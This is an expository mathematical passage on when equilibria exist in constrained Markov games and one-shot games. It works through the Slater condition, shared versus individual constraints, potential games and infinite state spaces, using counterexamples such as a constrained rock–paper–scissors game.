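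In the published version of the paper, Altman and colleagues add that one could skip the fixed-point argument. Written in terms of occupancy measures, the problem is a one-shot game in which each player picks a point from a continuous set, subject to constraints that depend on the other players' choices. Debreu's 1952 theorem and Arrow and Debreu's 1954 theorem already cover such games. Both theorems assume that the feasible sets vary continuously, which the Slater condition guarantees.

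The strong Slater condition is easy to meet in the mobile-phone example. A phone's average power depends on that phone alone, so any policy that keeps it below the cap meets the condition. If each phone also had to achieve a minimum data rate, it would need a single policy that exceeds this rate even when all the other phones transmit at full power.

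## What goes wrong when the conditions are weakened

The existence proofs assume that every player can stay within its limits with room to spare, whatever the others do. This assumption is doubtful in many applications, but if it is weakened when each constraint applies to only one player, the game may have no equilibrium. This can happen when a player can only just meet its limit. It can also happen when some profiles satisfy every limit comfortably but others leave a player with no feasible response.

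### Four conditions in order of strength

| Condition | What it requires | Does it guarantee an equilibrium under individual constraints? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Slater condition | Each player has one policy that meets its limits with a fixed margin against all policies of the others | Yes |
| Slater condition | Whatever the others do, each player has a response that meets its limits with room to spare | Yes |
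| Feasible response to every profile | Whatever the others do, each player has a response that meets its limits, perhaps exactly | No |
| Joint feasibility | At least one profile meets all the limits of all players | No |

Each condition implies the one below it. This is obvious except for the last step, from a feasible response for each player to a profile that is feasible for all players at once. Here the fixed-point argument helps again. Let every player answer the others with its whole set of feasible responses instead of only the best ones. In terms of occupancy measures these sets are non-empty, convex and upper semicontinuous, so Kakutani's theorem gives a profile in which every player's policy is a feasible response to the others. (If the game never starts in some states, one changes the start and loosens the limits slightly, as before, and then takes a limit.)

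As the compactness argument in the previous section showed, the Slater condition also provides a common margin in a finite discounted game. In symbols,

$$\min_{\pi_{-i}} \max_{\pi_i} \min_j \big[\kappa_i^j - C_i^j(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\big] > 0.$$

In the corridor with a limit on player 1 alone, this margin is $\delta$, because player 1 can always stay out.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, note that the same reasoning works with countably many states. For more general state spaces, the costs may not be jointly continuous in all policies, and for one of their theorems they assume the common margin outright.

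Letting the player respond with a history-dependent policy does not weaken the Slater condition. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2021) explains that some stationary policy has the same costs. It also calls the version in which the response may vary the usual one for constrained games, citing Altman and Shwartz. This supports Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's reading of Altman and Shwartz over Singh and Hemachandra's.

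### The corridor as its limit goes to zero

In the corridor, suppose the limit $x_1 x_2 \le \delta$ applies only to player 1. For $\delta > 0$, the game satisfies even the strong Slater condition, because staying out is a safe policy. If $0 < \delta < \tfrac12$, the best responses worked out earlier intersect only at $(x_1, x_2) = (\tfrac12, 2\delta)$, which is therefore the only stationary equilibrium.

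Now let $\delta = 0$. Player 1 still has a feasible response to everything player 2 might do, namely $x_1 = 0$, but it no longer has any room to spare. Going through player 1's choices now rules out every profile:

- If $x_1 > \tfrac12$, player 2 enters for certain, and player 1 may not enter at all.
- If $x_1 < \tfrac12$, player 2 stays out, and player 1 enters for certain.
- If $x_1 = \tfrac12$, the limit requires $x_2 = 0$, and against $x_2 = 0$ player 1 would rather enter for certain.

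The equilibria for positive $\delta$ converge to the profile $(\tfrac12, 0)$, which satisfies the constraint at $\delta = 0$. At $\delta = 0.001$, player 2 enters with probability 0.002, which is just enough to stop player 1 from going above $\tfrac12$. In the limit, player 2 never enters, so player 1 can raise its reward from $\tfrac12$ to 1. Player 1's possible gain from deviating is therefore 0 for every positive $\delta$ but $\tfrac12$ at $\delta = 0$.

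Without slack in the constraints, the proof fails at the mixing argument. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) isolates this step for games with undiscounted total rewards. Under the Slater condition, if the other players' policies converge, then every feasible response to the limit is a limit of feasible responses to those policies. As shown earlier, this property fails at $x_2 = 0$ in the corridor with $\delta = 0$.

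When the constraints lack slack, a small change in the parameters can make a player's optimal policy jump. With a single player, this is only a nuisance, since an optimal policy still exists for each value of the parameters. In a game, the parameter is another player's policy, and that player reacts to the jump, so there may be no equilibrium.

The corridor still has no equilibrium when policies can react to past play. With a limit of zero, meetings must have probability zero, so player 2 can only lose by entering and never enters in equilibrium. Player 2 has no incentive to deviate only if player 1 enters with probability at most $\tfrac12$ after every history that can occur. Player 1 therefore has a positive probability of staying out for the first $k$ steps, for any $k$. Everything player 1 does with positive probability must give it the same expected total reward, so its equilibrium reward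 equals what it gets when it stays out for the first $k$ steps, which is at most $\gamma^k$. Since this holds for every $k$, the reward is zero. But player 1 could earn $1-\gamma$ without risking a meeting by entering at the first step, when player 2 is certain to be out, and staying out from then on.

The example also shows that non-empty feasible response sets are not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. In the corridor with $\delta = 0$, each player has a non-empty feasible response set whatever the others choose, and each player's reward and cost are linear in that player's own choice. Debreu's 1952 theorem also requires the feasible response sets to vary continuously, so one should be careful with the common summary, given by Jordan and Kamgarpour, that its key assumption is non-emptiness.

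### Approximate equilibria at a limit of zero

The corridor with $\delta = 0$ has no equilibrium, but it has two different kinds of approximate equilibrium. One is illustrated by the profile $(0, \varepsilon)$, in which player 2 enters the empty corridor with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Player 2 loses only $\varepsilon$ by doing this, but player 1 then can't enter with any positive probability without violating the limit. The profile satisfies the limit exactly, and neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a permitted deviation.

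The other kind allows small violations. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak call a profile an approximate equilibrium if every cost is at most $\varepsilon$ above its limit and no deviation that respects the original limits gains more than $\varepsilon$. They prove that such profiles exist in a large class of games and remark that their proof does not need the Slater condition. In a finite game, existence follows from raising every limit by $\varepsilon$. A player who could just meet the old limits can meet the new ones with room to spare, so the loosened game has an equilibrium. Any deviation that respects the old limits also respects the new ones, so it gains nothing. In the corridor this gives the profile $(\tfrac12, 2\varepsilon)$, with a meeting probability of $\varepsilon$ although the original limit is zero.

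However small $\varepsilon$ is, player 1 earns 0 in the first profile and $\tfrac12$ in the second. We therefore learn little about how such a game should be played from an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium, because the answer depends on which kind of error we tolerate. Very tight positive limits cause a related problem. Making player 1 willing to play $x_1 = \tfrac12$ would require a penalty of $1/(2\delta)$ per unit of meeting probability, which grows without bound as $\delta$ shrinks.

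### Limits that only the other player can meet

Joint feasibility is weaker still, since it allows some policies of the others to leave a player with no feasible response at all. Jordan and Kamgarpour give a very simple game in which this destroys every equilibrium. Two players choose efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and each pays for its own effort:

$$u_1 = -x_1, \qquad u_2 = -x_2.$$

Player 1's constraint is $x_2 \ge 0.5$ and player 2's is $x_1 \ge 0.5$, so each player's constraint depends only on the other's effort. For example, two neighbours on a river might each pay to maintain a dyke that protects only the other.

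At any feasible profile, both efforts are at least 0.5. Player 1 can then cut its effort to 0 and raise its reward by at least 0.5. This floods player 2, but player 1's constraint still holds because player 2's effort has not changed. So no feasible profile is an equilibrium. The profile $(1,1)$ satisfies both constraints with 0.5 to spare, so requiring a strictly feasible joint profile would not guarantee an equilibrium. The rewards and constraints are all linear and the feasible profiles form a square, so nonconvexity does not cause the failure either.

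Jordan and Kamgarpour's proof incorrectly gives each player's feasible response set as the interval from 0.5 to 1. Player 1's own effort does not appear in its constraint, so the correct set is the interval from 0 to 1 if $x_2 \ge 0.5$, and empty otherwise. The conclusion still holds, because the proof relies on the deviation to 0, which the correct set contains.

Unlike the corridor, this game has no approximate equilibria that respect the limits unless $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. If small violations are also tolerated, the profile $(0.5-\varepsilon, 0.5-\varepsilon)$ qualifies, but only vacuously. Both players are slightly over their limits and neither can get back within them alone, so neither has a permitted deviation.

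Repetition makes a difference here, although it did not in the corridor. Suppose the players meet at every step, either work or rest, and discount with $\gamma = \tfrac12$. Let both rest at the first step and work at every later one, and let each stop working for good if the other fails to work when it should. Each then works with discounted frequency exactly 0.5. If player 1 first shirks at step $t$, player 2's frequency of work drops to $\tfrac12 - (\tfrac12)^{t+1}$, which breaks player 1's constraint. Shirking is therefore not a permitted deviation, and the profile is a constrained Nash equilibrium in history-dependent policies. It relies on player 2's threat to make player 1's constraint impossible to meet, which is not possible with stationary policies.

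### A mediator does not help

Ni and colleagues show that correlated equilibria can also fail to exist, even when the players have identical rewards. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator coordinates the players by drawing a joint action at random and privately recommending to each player its part of it, and no player gains by departing from its recommendations. This is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

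In this example, each of two players chooses action 1 or 2. Both earn 1 if player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 2, and both earn 0 otherwise. Player 1's constraint is that both choose 1 with probability $p_{11} \ge \tfrac12$, and player 2's is that the rewarded pair has probability $p_{12} \ge \tfrac13$. A mediator can satisfy both constraints strictly, for example by choosing $p_{11} = 0.6$ and $p_{12} = 0.4$.

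But suppose player 2 plays action 2 even when the mediator recommends action 1. This moves all the probability $p_{11}$ to the rewarded pair, so player 2's reward rises by at least $\tfrac12$ and its own constraint has more slack. Player 1 also earns more, but its constraint fails because $p_{11}$ is now 0. That constraint applies only to player 1, so it does not rule out player 2's deviation. Player 2 can gain this way at every feasible distribution, so none is an equilibrium.

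The Slater condition fails in this game because of distributions that no sensible mediator would recommend. If both players choose action 2 with certainty, player 1 cannot raise $p_{11}$ above 0 by deviating, because player 2 still chooses 2. Player 2 cannot raise $p_{12}$ above 0 either, because player 1 still chooses 2.

### What "necessary" means

Ni and colleagues conclude from this example that a Slater-type condition is necessary for existence when each player has its own constraints. This is right in the sense that the theorem would be false if the condition were simply dropped. But some games that violate the condition still have an equilibrium, because the condition concerns only the costs, while existence also depends on the rewards. If the two neighbours enjoyed working on their dykes, with $u_i = x_i$, the profile $(1,1)$ would be an equilibrium, although the Slater condition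 would still fail.

For some constraints, the condition can fail and an equilibrium still exists whatever the rewards. Suppose player 1 must never enter the corridor, so that $x_1 \le 0$. Player 1 can't stay strictly below this limit, so the condition fails. But its feasible response set is always the single point $x_1 = 0$, whatever player 2 does, so the set cannot shrink suddenly. We can delete the action "enter" and apply the ordinary theorem for games without constraints. An equilibrium can fail to exist only if a player's feasible set changes with the others' behaviour.

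### Is the condition realistic for collision avoidance?

Ni and colleagues consider the condition often unrealistic for traffic, because it means that each vehicle can guarantee its own safety by adjusting its own policy. How serious this objection is depends on the situation and on the limit. For a player with a single constrained cost, the Slater condition says exactly that

$$\kappa_i > \max_{\pi_{-i}} \min_{\pi_i} C_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

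The Slater condition requires the limit to exceed the lowest cost that the player can achieve when the others behave in the worst possible way for it. A car waiting at the entrance to a narrow road meets this condition for any positive limit if it is safe where it stands. A car already in fast traffic may not, since it can brake or swerve but can't stop another driver from running into it. Suppose the most defensive driving leaves a 2% chance of a collision per trip when the surrounding drivers behave as dangerously as possible, and a 0.01% chance in ordinary traffic. Then the car can easily stay within a limit of 0.1% in practice, but the Slater condition fails.

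A collision limit of zero always violates the condition, because the frequency of collisions cannot be below zero. The existence theorem therefore never applies to this requirement, even though it looks the safest. A small positive limit restores the condition if the player has a perfectly safe option, but the corridor example is a reason for caution, since its equilibrium then depends on player 2 entering with a probability of only $2\delta$.

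The Slater condition is severe in large part because the worst case includes drivers who ram other cars on purpose. A modeller willing to assume that nobody drives like that can remove those actions from the game. The condition then has to hold only against the remaining policies, which is far more plausible, but any safety guarantee also holds only as long as the other drivers keep to those policies. Alternatively, the modeller can make the collision limit bind every driver, so that no one may deviate in a way that endangers another. Under such shared constraints, much weaker conditions can be enough for an equilibrium to exist.

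## When all players share the same constraints

If every player must respect every limit, no player can gain by making another player exceed their limit. In the corridor, this restores an equilibrium at $\delta = 0$, where the version with an individual constraint has none. The limit $x_1 x_2 \le 0$ now binds both players, so in every feasible profile at least one of them never enters. In the profile $(1,0)$, player 1 always enters and player 2 never does. Player 1 already earns its highest possible reward. Player 2 would earn 1 by entering, but that would cause meetings, which player 2 must now also prevent. So $(1,0)$ is an equilibrium.

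It is also the only stationary equilibrium. If player 2 stays out, player 1 wants to enter with certainty. If player 2 enters with positive probability, player 1 must stay out, and player 2 then loses by entering.

When the limit is positive, sharing the constraint adds equilibria. For $0 < \delta \le \tfrac12$, every profile with $x_1 x_2 = \delta$ and $\tfrac12 \le x_1 \le 1$ is an equilibrium. One end of this curve, $(\tfrac12, 2\delta)$, is the only equilibrium under the individual constraint. Both players prefer the other end, $(1,\delta)$, where player 1 earns 1 instead of $\tfrac12$ and player 2 earns $\delta$ instead of 0. As $\delta$ goes to zero, $(1,\delta)$ converges to the equilibrium $(1,0)$.

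The classical existence theorem for finite Markov games also covers shared constraints, since one can give every player a copy of each limit. But the theorem's Slater condition then becomes harder to meet. For example, if ten cars share a limit on the total number of collisions, the condition requires each car to be able to keep the total below the limit whatever the others do. No car can do this, because it cannot stop two others from hitting each other. Shared constraints therefore need their own existence theorems.

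### Debreu's and Rosen's theorems

The main results concern one-shot games in which each player $i$ chooses a point $x_i$ from a closed, bounded and convex set $X_i$ in finite-dimensional space. The point could be a quantity, such as an amount of traffic, or a list of action probabilities.

Debreu's 1952 theorem allows each player's feasible response set $F_i(x_{-i})$ to depend on the others' choices. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu’s social equilibrium existence theorem*, illustrate this with a supermarket shopper, whose budget depends on what an employer pays and on prices that other people's choices determine. In their statement of the theorem, each reward $u_i$ is continuous, and it is quasi-concave in $x_i$, meaning that the choices at least as good as any given one form a convex set. Each $F_i(x_{-i})$ is non-empty, convex, and varies continuously with $x_{-i}$. The proof uses the same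 argument as for finite Markov games, where continuity of the feasible responses keeps the best responses from jumping.

This theorem does not distinguish between individual and shared constraints, and its assumptions are often too strong for shared ones. Jordan and Kamgarpour simulate a game in which five players each send between 0 and 10 units of traffic along a path through a network. The total on one link may not exceed 2.7. If one player sends 10 units over this link, the other players have no feasible response, so Debreu's theorem does not apply.

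*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) shows that an equilibrium exists if the profiles that satisfy all the shared constraints form a non-empty, closed and convex set $K$, and each $u_i$ is continuous and concave in $x_i$. This holds even if some choices leave the other players without a feasible response. The routing game qualifies because limits on sums of flows define a convex set.

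The proof is short. For two profiles $x$ and $y$ in $K$, let

$$\varphi(x,y) = \sum_i u_i(y_i, x_{-i}).$$

Map each $x$ to the set of all $y$ in $K$ that maximise $\varphi(x,y)$. This set is non-empty and convex, and the map satisfies Kakutani's condition on limits because $K$ does not depend on $x$. So the map has a fixed point $x^*$. If player $i$ had a permitted and profitable deviation $x_i'$, the profile $(x_i', x^*_{-i})$ would also lie in $K$ and would give a higher value of $\varphi(x^*, \cdot)$ than $x^*$ does, which is a contradiction. The last step requires shared constraints, because under individual constraints a permitted deviation can lead out of $K$.

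This construction finds only some of the equilibria. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1, and user $i$ values $x_i$ units at $x_i - x_i^2/2$. Every split that uses up the capacity is an equilibrium, because neither user may take more and neither wants less. Rosen's map has a single fixed point, the even split. Dutang (2013), in *Existence Theorems for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, calls such equilibria variational. In a variational equilibrium, all players have the same Lagrange multiplier on the shared constraint, which here is the value per unit of a little extra capacity. At the even split this value is 0.5 for both users, while at the split $(0.8, 0.2)$ it is 0.2 for the first user and 0.8 for the second.

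Convexity of $K$ is a strong assumption when players choose probabilities, because the chance of a joint event is the product of their probabilities. In the corridor with $\delta = 0.1$, the profiles $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$ are both feasible. The profile halfway between them, $(0.55, 0.55)$, has a meeting probability of about 0.3, which exceeds $\delta$.

### Feasible sets that are convex for one player at a time

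The corridor's feasible set has a weaker property. If one player's probability is fixed, the other's feasible probabilities form an interval. In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Jordan and Kamgarpour ask whether this is enough. They write the shared constraints as $g_j(x) \ge 0$ and assume that each $g_j$, like each reward $u_i$, is concave in every player's own choice when the other choices are fixed.

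They add a condition on the boundary of the feasible set, a version of what optimisation theorists call a constraint qualification. At every feasible $x$, each player $i$ must have a direction $d_i$ that increases all the constraint functions that are exactly at their limit:

$$d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} g_j(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \text{ with } g_j(x) = 0.$$

Two of their examples show what this condition excludes and allows. In both, each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. The example from the second section has the constraint $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12) \ge 0$, so its feasible set consists of two squares that touch at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Both derivatives of the constraint function are zero at this point, so the condition fails, and the set of feasible responses changes abruptly there.

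In the other example, the same product must lie between $1/111$ and $1/11$. The feasible set consists of two separate curved bands, one with both numbers above $\tfrac12$ and one with both below. Neither Debreu's theorem nor Rosen's applies, since the set is not convex and a player who chooses exactly $\tfrac12$ leaves the other without a feasible response. But the derivatives are nonzero everywhere on the boundary, so Jordan and Kamgarpour's condition holds.

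Their existence proof looks for an equilibrium inside a single connected piece of the feasible set. It has five steps:

1. Given the others' choices, a player's feasible responses form a convex set, so they all lie in the same connected piece. No player can leave a piece by a permitted deviation.
2. The condition on the boundary makes these sets of responses vary continuously within the piece.
3. The piece is contractible, which means that one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. A disc is contractible and a ring is not. To shrink the piece, Jordan and Kamgarpour move one player after another to the centre of its feasible responses.
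4. Players give their best responses in turn. After a small change to the rewards, which a limit argument later removes, each best response is unique and varies continuously.
5. A full round of best responses is then a continuous map from the piece to itself. By a fixed-point theorem of Samuel Eilenberg, Deane Montgomery and Edward Begle for contractible sets, some profile does not change in the round. Each player moves only once per round, so every player is already giving a best response.

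The players have to move in turn because simultaneous best responses can violate the constraint. In the corridor with $\delta = 0.1$, suppose play is at $(0.6, 0.1)$. Player 1's best response is 1 and player 2's is $1/6$, but together these give a meeting probability of $1/6$, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. If player 1 moves first, player 2's best response is then 0.1, and play reaches the equilibrium $(1, 0.1)$.

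When two players each choose a single number, the intermediate value theorem is enough to show that each connected piece contains an equilibrium. The values of $x_1$ that occur in a piece form an interval. Let $b_2(x_1)$ be player 2's best response to $x_1$, and $b_1(x_2)$ player 1's best response to $x_2$. Then $x_1 \mapsto b_1(b_2(x_1))$ is a continuous map from this interval to itself, so it leaves some $x_1$ unchanged. The example with two bands therefore has at least two equilibria, one in each band, whatever the rewards.

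The boundary condition is not necessary. It fails in the corridor at $\delta = 0$, where $(1,0)$ is still an equilibrium. It also fails for the two touching squares, where an equilibrium always exists if the rewards are continuous and concave in each player's own choice. Restricting both players to either square gives an ordinary game with an equilibrium. By concavity, that point is also an equilibrium of the full game unless it is the shared corner and some player gains by moving into the other square. If the corner is an equilibrium of both restricted games, no player gains by moving into either square, so the corner is an equilibrium of the full game.

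### A shared constraint with no stationary equilibrium

Jordan and Kamgarpour state their theorem for any number of players and for choices of any dimension, but it is false in this generality. Rock–paper–scissors with a shared constraint is a counterexample. A win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a draw pays 0. Both players must keep the probability of a draw at 0.4 or more. If player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $p = (p_R, p_P, p_S)$ and player 2 with probabilities $q$, the constraint is

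$$p_R q_R + p_P q_P + p_S q_S \ge 0.4.$$

This game satisfies all the assumptions. The rewards and the constraint are linear in each player's own probabilities. The boundary condition could fail only if a player chose the three moves with equal probability. The probability of a draw would then be $1/3$ whatever the other player did, which violates the constraint, so no feasible profile contains an even mix. The players can also satisfy the constraint by a wide margin, for instance if both always play rock.

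To see that there is no equilibrium, suppose $(p,q)$ were one.

- **Neither player uses all three moves.** Against $q$, player 1's moves earn $m = (q_S - q_P,\ q_R - q_S,\ q_P - q_R)$. These numbers add up to zero, and so does their average weighted by $q$. If player 1 uses all three moves, it can therefore add a small multiple of $m$ to its probabilities without changing the chance of a draw, and its reward rises unless $m = 0$. But $m = 0$ only if $q$ is an even mix, which is infeasible. The same holds for player 2.
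- **They do not leave out the same move.** Suppose both leave out scissors. Paper then earns 1 more than rock. If the chance of a draw is above 0.4, anyone who uses rock can shift a little towards paper, and if both always play paper, either can shift a little towards scissors. If the chance of a draw is exactly 0.4, it is below one half, so one player mostly plays rock and the other mostly paper. The one who mostly plays rock gains by shifting towards paper, and this also makes draws more likely.
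- **They do not leave out different moves.** Suppose player 1 leaves out scissors and player 2 leaves out rock. Draws then happen only when both play paper, so $q_P \ge 0.4$. Player 1 uses rock, since otherwise both would leave it out. Shifting from rock to scissors raises player 1's reward by $3q_P - 1 \ge 0.2$ per unit of probability and does not make draws less likely.

By symmetry, these cases cover all the others.

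The proof's error is in the step that shrinks a connected piece to a point. Jordan and Kamgarpour argue that moving a player to the centre of its feasible responses removes that player's dimensions, so that only a point remains once every player has moved. But player 1's new position depends on player 2's original position, and player 2's new position depends on player 1's new position, so the end result can still vary with the starting positions.

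In the example, a strategy has a feasible response only if it gives some move a probability of at least 0.4. These strategies form a triangle with a hole around the even mix, and the best responses cycle around the hole. If player 1 plays rock, player 2 answers with 40% rock and 60% paper. Player 1's best response is then paper, which player 2 answers with 40% paper and 60% scissors, and the cycle continues forever. With two actions per player, a strategy is a single number, so there can be no hole of this kind.

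Rock–paper–scissors is a constrained Markov game with one state, and its stationary policies are the strategies just considered. So under shared constraints, a stationary equilibrium may not exist even when some joint profile strictly satisfies the constraints. The Slater condition fails here because a player whose opponent plays each move with probability $1/3$ cannot raise the chance of a draw above $1/3$.

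Policies that change over time can restore an equilibrium. Suppose the discount factor satisfies $\gamma^{10} = 0.1$ ($\gamma \approx 0.794$), and both players mix evenly for ten rounds and then play rock forever. The discounted frequency of draws is $0.9 \times \tfrac13 + 0.1 = 0.4$. Against an opponent who plays this way, no policy achieves more draws, and a policy achieves as many only if it plays rock in every round after the tenth. During the first ten rounds, a player's expected reward is zero whatever they do. Therefore, no permitted deviation increases either player's expected reward.

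A mediator can also restore an equilibrium. Suppose the mediator recommends each of the three draws with probability $0.4/3$ and each of the six decisive pairs of moves with probability 0.1. A player told to play rock then expects the other to play rock with probability 0.4, and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Any departure from the recommendation lowers the chance of a draw and breaks the limit. Ni and colleagues prove that constrained correlated equilibria exist in finite-horizon Markov games with shared constraints under a much weaker condition than the Slater condition.

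### Games with a potential

For one class of games, joint feasibility really is enough, and the result applies to Markov games without any change. In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ records every player's gain from a unilateral change:

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi).$$

The simplest example is a team whose members all have the same reward, which then serves as $\Phi$.

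Suppose $\Phi$ is continuous and at least one stationary profile satisfies the shared constraints. The set of feasible profiles is closed and bounded, so $\Phi$ has a maximum on it at some $\pi^*$. If a player could raise its reward by a permitted deviation from $\pi^*$, the new profile would also be feasible, because a permitted deviation must respect every constraint. But $\Phi$ would then be higher at the new profile than at its maximum, which is a contradiction, so $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium.

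The argument needs no convexity, Slater condition or fixed-point theorem, so it works even when the constraints have no slack. Jordan and Kamgarpour define a potential game using only feasible profiles and permitted deviations, and the shared corridor at $\delta = 0$ is a potential game under their definition. One potential is $\Phi(x_1, 0) = x_1$ and $\Phi(0, x_2) = -x_2$, which works because only player 1 can move along the first branch of the feasible set and only player 2 along the second. Its maximum is at $(1,0)$, the equilibrium found earlier.

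The argument fails under individual constraints, for example in the game of the two neighbours and their dykes. Its potential, $\Phi = -x_1 - x_2$, has its maximum over the feasible profiles at $(0.5, 0.5)$. With individual constraints, player 1 can cut its effort to 0. This raises $\Phi$ from −1 to −0.5 but floods player 2, so the new profile is infeasible. If both players must satisfy both constraints, player 1 cannot make this change, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ is an equilibrium.

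Exact potentials are rare in Markov games, so Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, allow an error. A function $\Phi$ is an α-potential if, whenever one player changes policy, the change in $\Phi$ differs from the change in that player's reward by at most $\alpha$. They show that if $\Phi$ is continuous and a feasible stationary profile exists, the game has a stationary ε-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > \alpha$. The profile that maximises $\Phi$ over the feasible set is again such an equilibrium, because a permitted deviation that gained more than $\alpha$ would raise $\Phi$ above its maximum.

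Das and Eksin point out that every Markov game has an α-potential for some $\alpha$. This makes the theorem very general, but its guarantee is weak when $\alpha$ is large. In rock–paper–scissors, both players can start at rock and return there in four switches: player 1 to paper, player 2 to scissors, player 1 to rock and player 2 to rock. The players who switch gain 1, 2, 2 and 1, a total of 6, while any function $\Phi$ returns to its starting value. For at least one switch, the gain must therefore differ from the change in $\Phi$ by 1.5 or more. No deviation in this game can gain more than 2, so a guarantee that no deviation gains more than 1.5 is almost useless.

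### From one-shot games to Markov games

Games without a potential need a fixed-point argument, which is difficult to apply to Markov games for two reasons. First, a player's reward may not be concave in its own policy. Second, its feasible policies may not form a convex set, as the earlier example with the risky action showed. This already violates the assumptions of Jordan and Kamgarpour, who leave Markov games for future work.

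This difficulty is manageable because the set of feasible responses is convex when responses are expressed as occupancy measures. If play starts in every state with positive probability, the set is therefore at least contractible when responses are expressed as policies. Dutang describes a more general form of Debreu's theorem that requires only that the sets of best responses be contractible and that the players' best achievable rewards vary continuously.

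The more serious difficulty is that the players randomise independently. For example, independent players can produce "both enter the corridor" or "both stay out", but not an equal mix of the two. The occupancy measures over joint actions that come from independent policies therefore do not form a convex set, so Rosen's argument does not apply to them. Rock–paper–scissors has only this second difficulty, since its rewards and constraint are linear in each player's own policy.

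*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives an existence proof for games without constraints that deals with the lack of concavity in a different way. In these games, a player's utility can be any differentiable concave function of the players' occupancy measures. For example, the utility can reward a team for spreading its visits evenly over the states. The best responses do not form a convex set of policies in these games either.

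Barakat and colleagues show that it is enough to look at small changes. Let $u_i$ be player $i$'s utility. If every policy profile visits every state with positive probability, there is a constant $C$ such that, for every profile $\pi$ and every deviation $\pi_i'$,

$$u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \le C \max_{\tilde\pi_i} \big\langle \nabla_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi),\ \tilde\pi_i - \pi_i \big\rangle.$$

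The right-hand side is $C$ times the largest gain estimated from the slope of $u_i$ at $\pi$. If the slope shows no gain from small changes in player $i$'s policy, then large changes give no gain either. For a full-support starting distribution $\mu$, $C$ is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\min_s \mu(s))$, so the bound is weaker when some states are rare at the start.

The rest of the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. The map used here moves each player's policy a small step in the direction in which that player's utility rises fastest, and then to the nearest valid policy. This map is continuous on the set of all policy profiles, which is convex even though the sets of best responses are not. At a fixed point, no player can gain by a small change, so by the inequality no player can gain by any change.

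The model has no constraints, and one can't simply add them by moving each player to the nearest feasible policy instead. The feasible policies may not form a convex set, in which case there can be several nearest ones, and for some policies of the others there may be none. A penalty avoids this problem. Let player $i$ maximise

$$V_i(\pi) - \beta \sum_j \big(\max\{0,\ C^j(\pi) - \kappa^j\}\big)^2,$$

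where $C^j$ and $\kappa^j$ are the shared costs and limits. For fixed policies of the others, this is a concave function of player $i$'s occupancy measure, so the theorem of Barakat and colleagues gives an equilibrium for every $\beta$. One can then let $\beta$ grow and take a limit.

The penalty method works if the Slater condition holds. Every player can then avoid the penalty altogether, so the violations must shrink to zero as $\beta$ grows, and the mixing argument from the second section shows that the limit is an equilibrium. Without the Slater condition, the players can get stuck at an infeasible profile. In rock–paper–scissors, suppose both players mix evenly. The chance of a draw is then $1/3$, which is below the required minimum, but neither player can change this chance or its own reward by acting alone. Even mixing is therefore an equilibrium of the penalised game for every $\beta$.

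A general theorem for stationary policies would need a condition that rules out such traps but is weaker than the Slater condition. No result published by December 2026 appears to provide one. Policies that depend on time or on past play give an equilibrium in rock–paper–scissors, but it also seems to be open whether they always do so when the shared constraints are jointly feasible.

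## Existence with infinitely many states

The classical existence proof requires finitely many states. Many models have infinitely many. A queue with no maximum length has countably many states, which can be listed as 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the position of a car has a continuum. With individual constraints and countably many states, the Slater condition still guarantees a stationary equilibrium as long as very large costs are rare enough. With a continuum of states, there may be no stationary equilibrium even if the constraints never bind, so the existence theorems either assume more about the game or establish only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

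### Frequencies that escape to infinity

Altman and Shwartz looked for a fixed point among all probability distributions over a player's state-action pairs. Kakutani's theorem and its extension to infinite-dimensional spaces both require this set to be compact, which means that every sequence in the set has a subsequence converging to a point of the set. The set is compact when there are finitely many states, but not when there are countably infinitely many. For example, if the first distribution puts all its weight on state 1, the second on state 2, and so on, no subsequence converges to a probability distribution.

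Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma (2006) avoid the problem by approximating the game with finite ones. They take finite sets of states $Z_1 \subset Z_2 \subset \dots$ that together fill the state space $S$, find an equilibrium for each finite game, and let the sets grow. For the costs in the finite games to converge to the true costs, they assume that

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\ \max_{s \in Z_m}\ \max_{a}\ P(S \setminus Z_{m+1} \mid s,a) = 0.$$

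In other words, play in $Z_m$ rarely jumps past $Z_{m+1}$ in one step. It therefore takes many steps to get from $Z_m$ to the edge of a much larger set, so discounting makes what happens there unimportant.

This condition is less restrictive than Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021) suggest. They point out that it fails for $Z_m = \{1,\dots,m\}$ if play always moves from state $s$ to state $s+2$. But the condition, as they state it, only requires some suitable sequence of sets, and $Z_m = \{1,\dots,2m\}$ works in their example. A suitable sequence always exists if the action sets are compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions, which they already assume. From any state in $Z_m$, the probability of jumping outside a finite set shrinks to zero as that set grows, and by Dini's theorem it does so uniformly over all actions in the finitely many states of $Z_m$. One can therefore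 choose $Z_{m+1}$ large enough to bring this probability below $1/m$.

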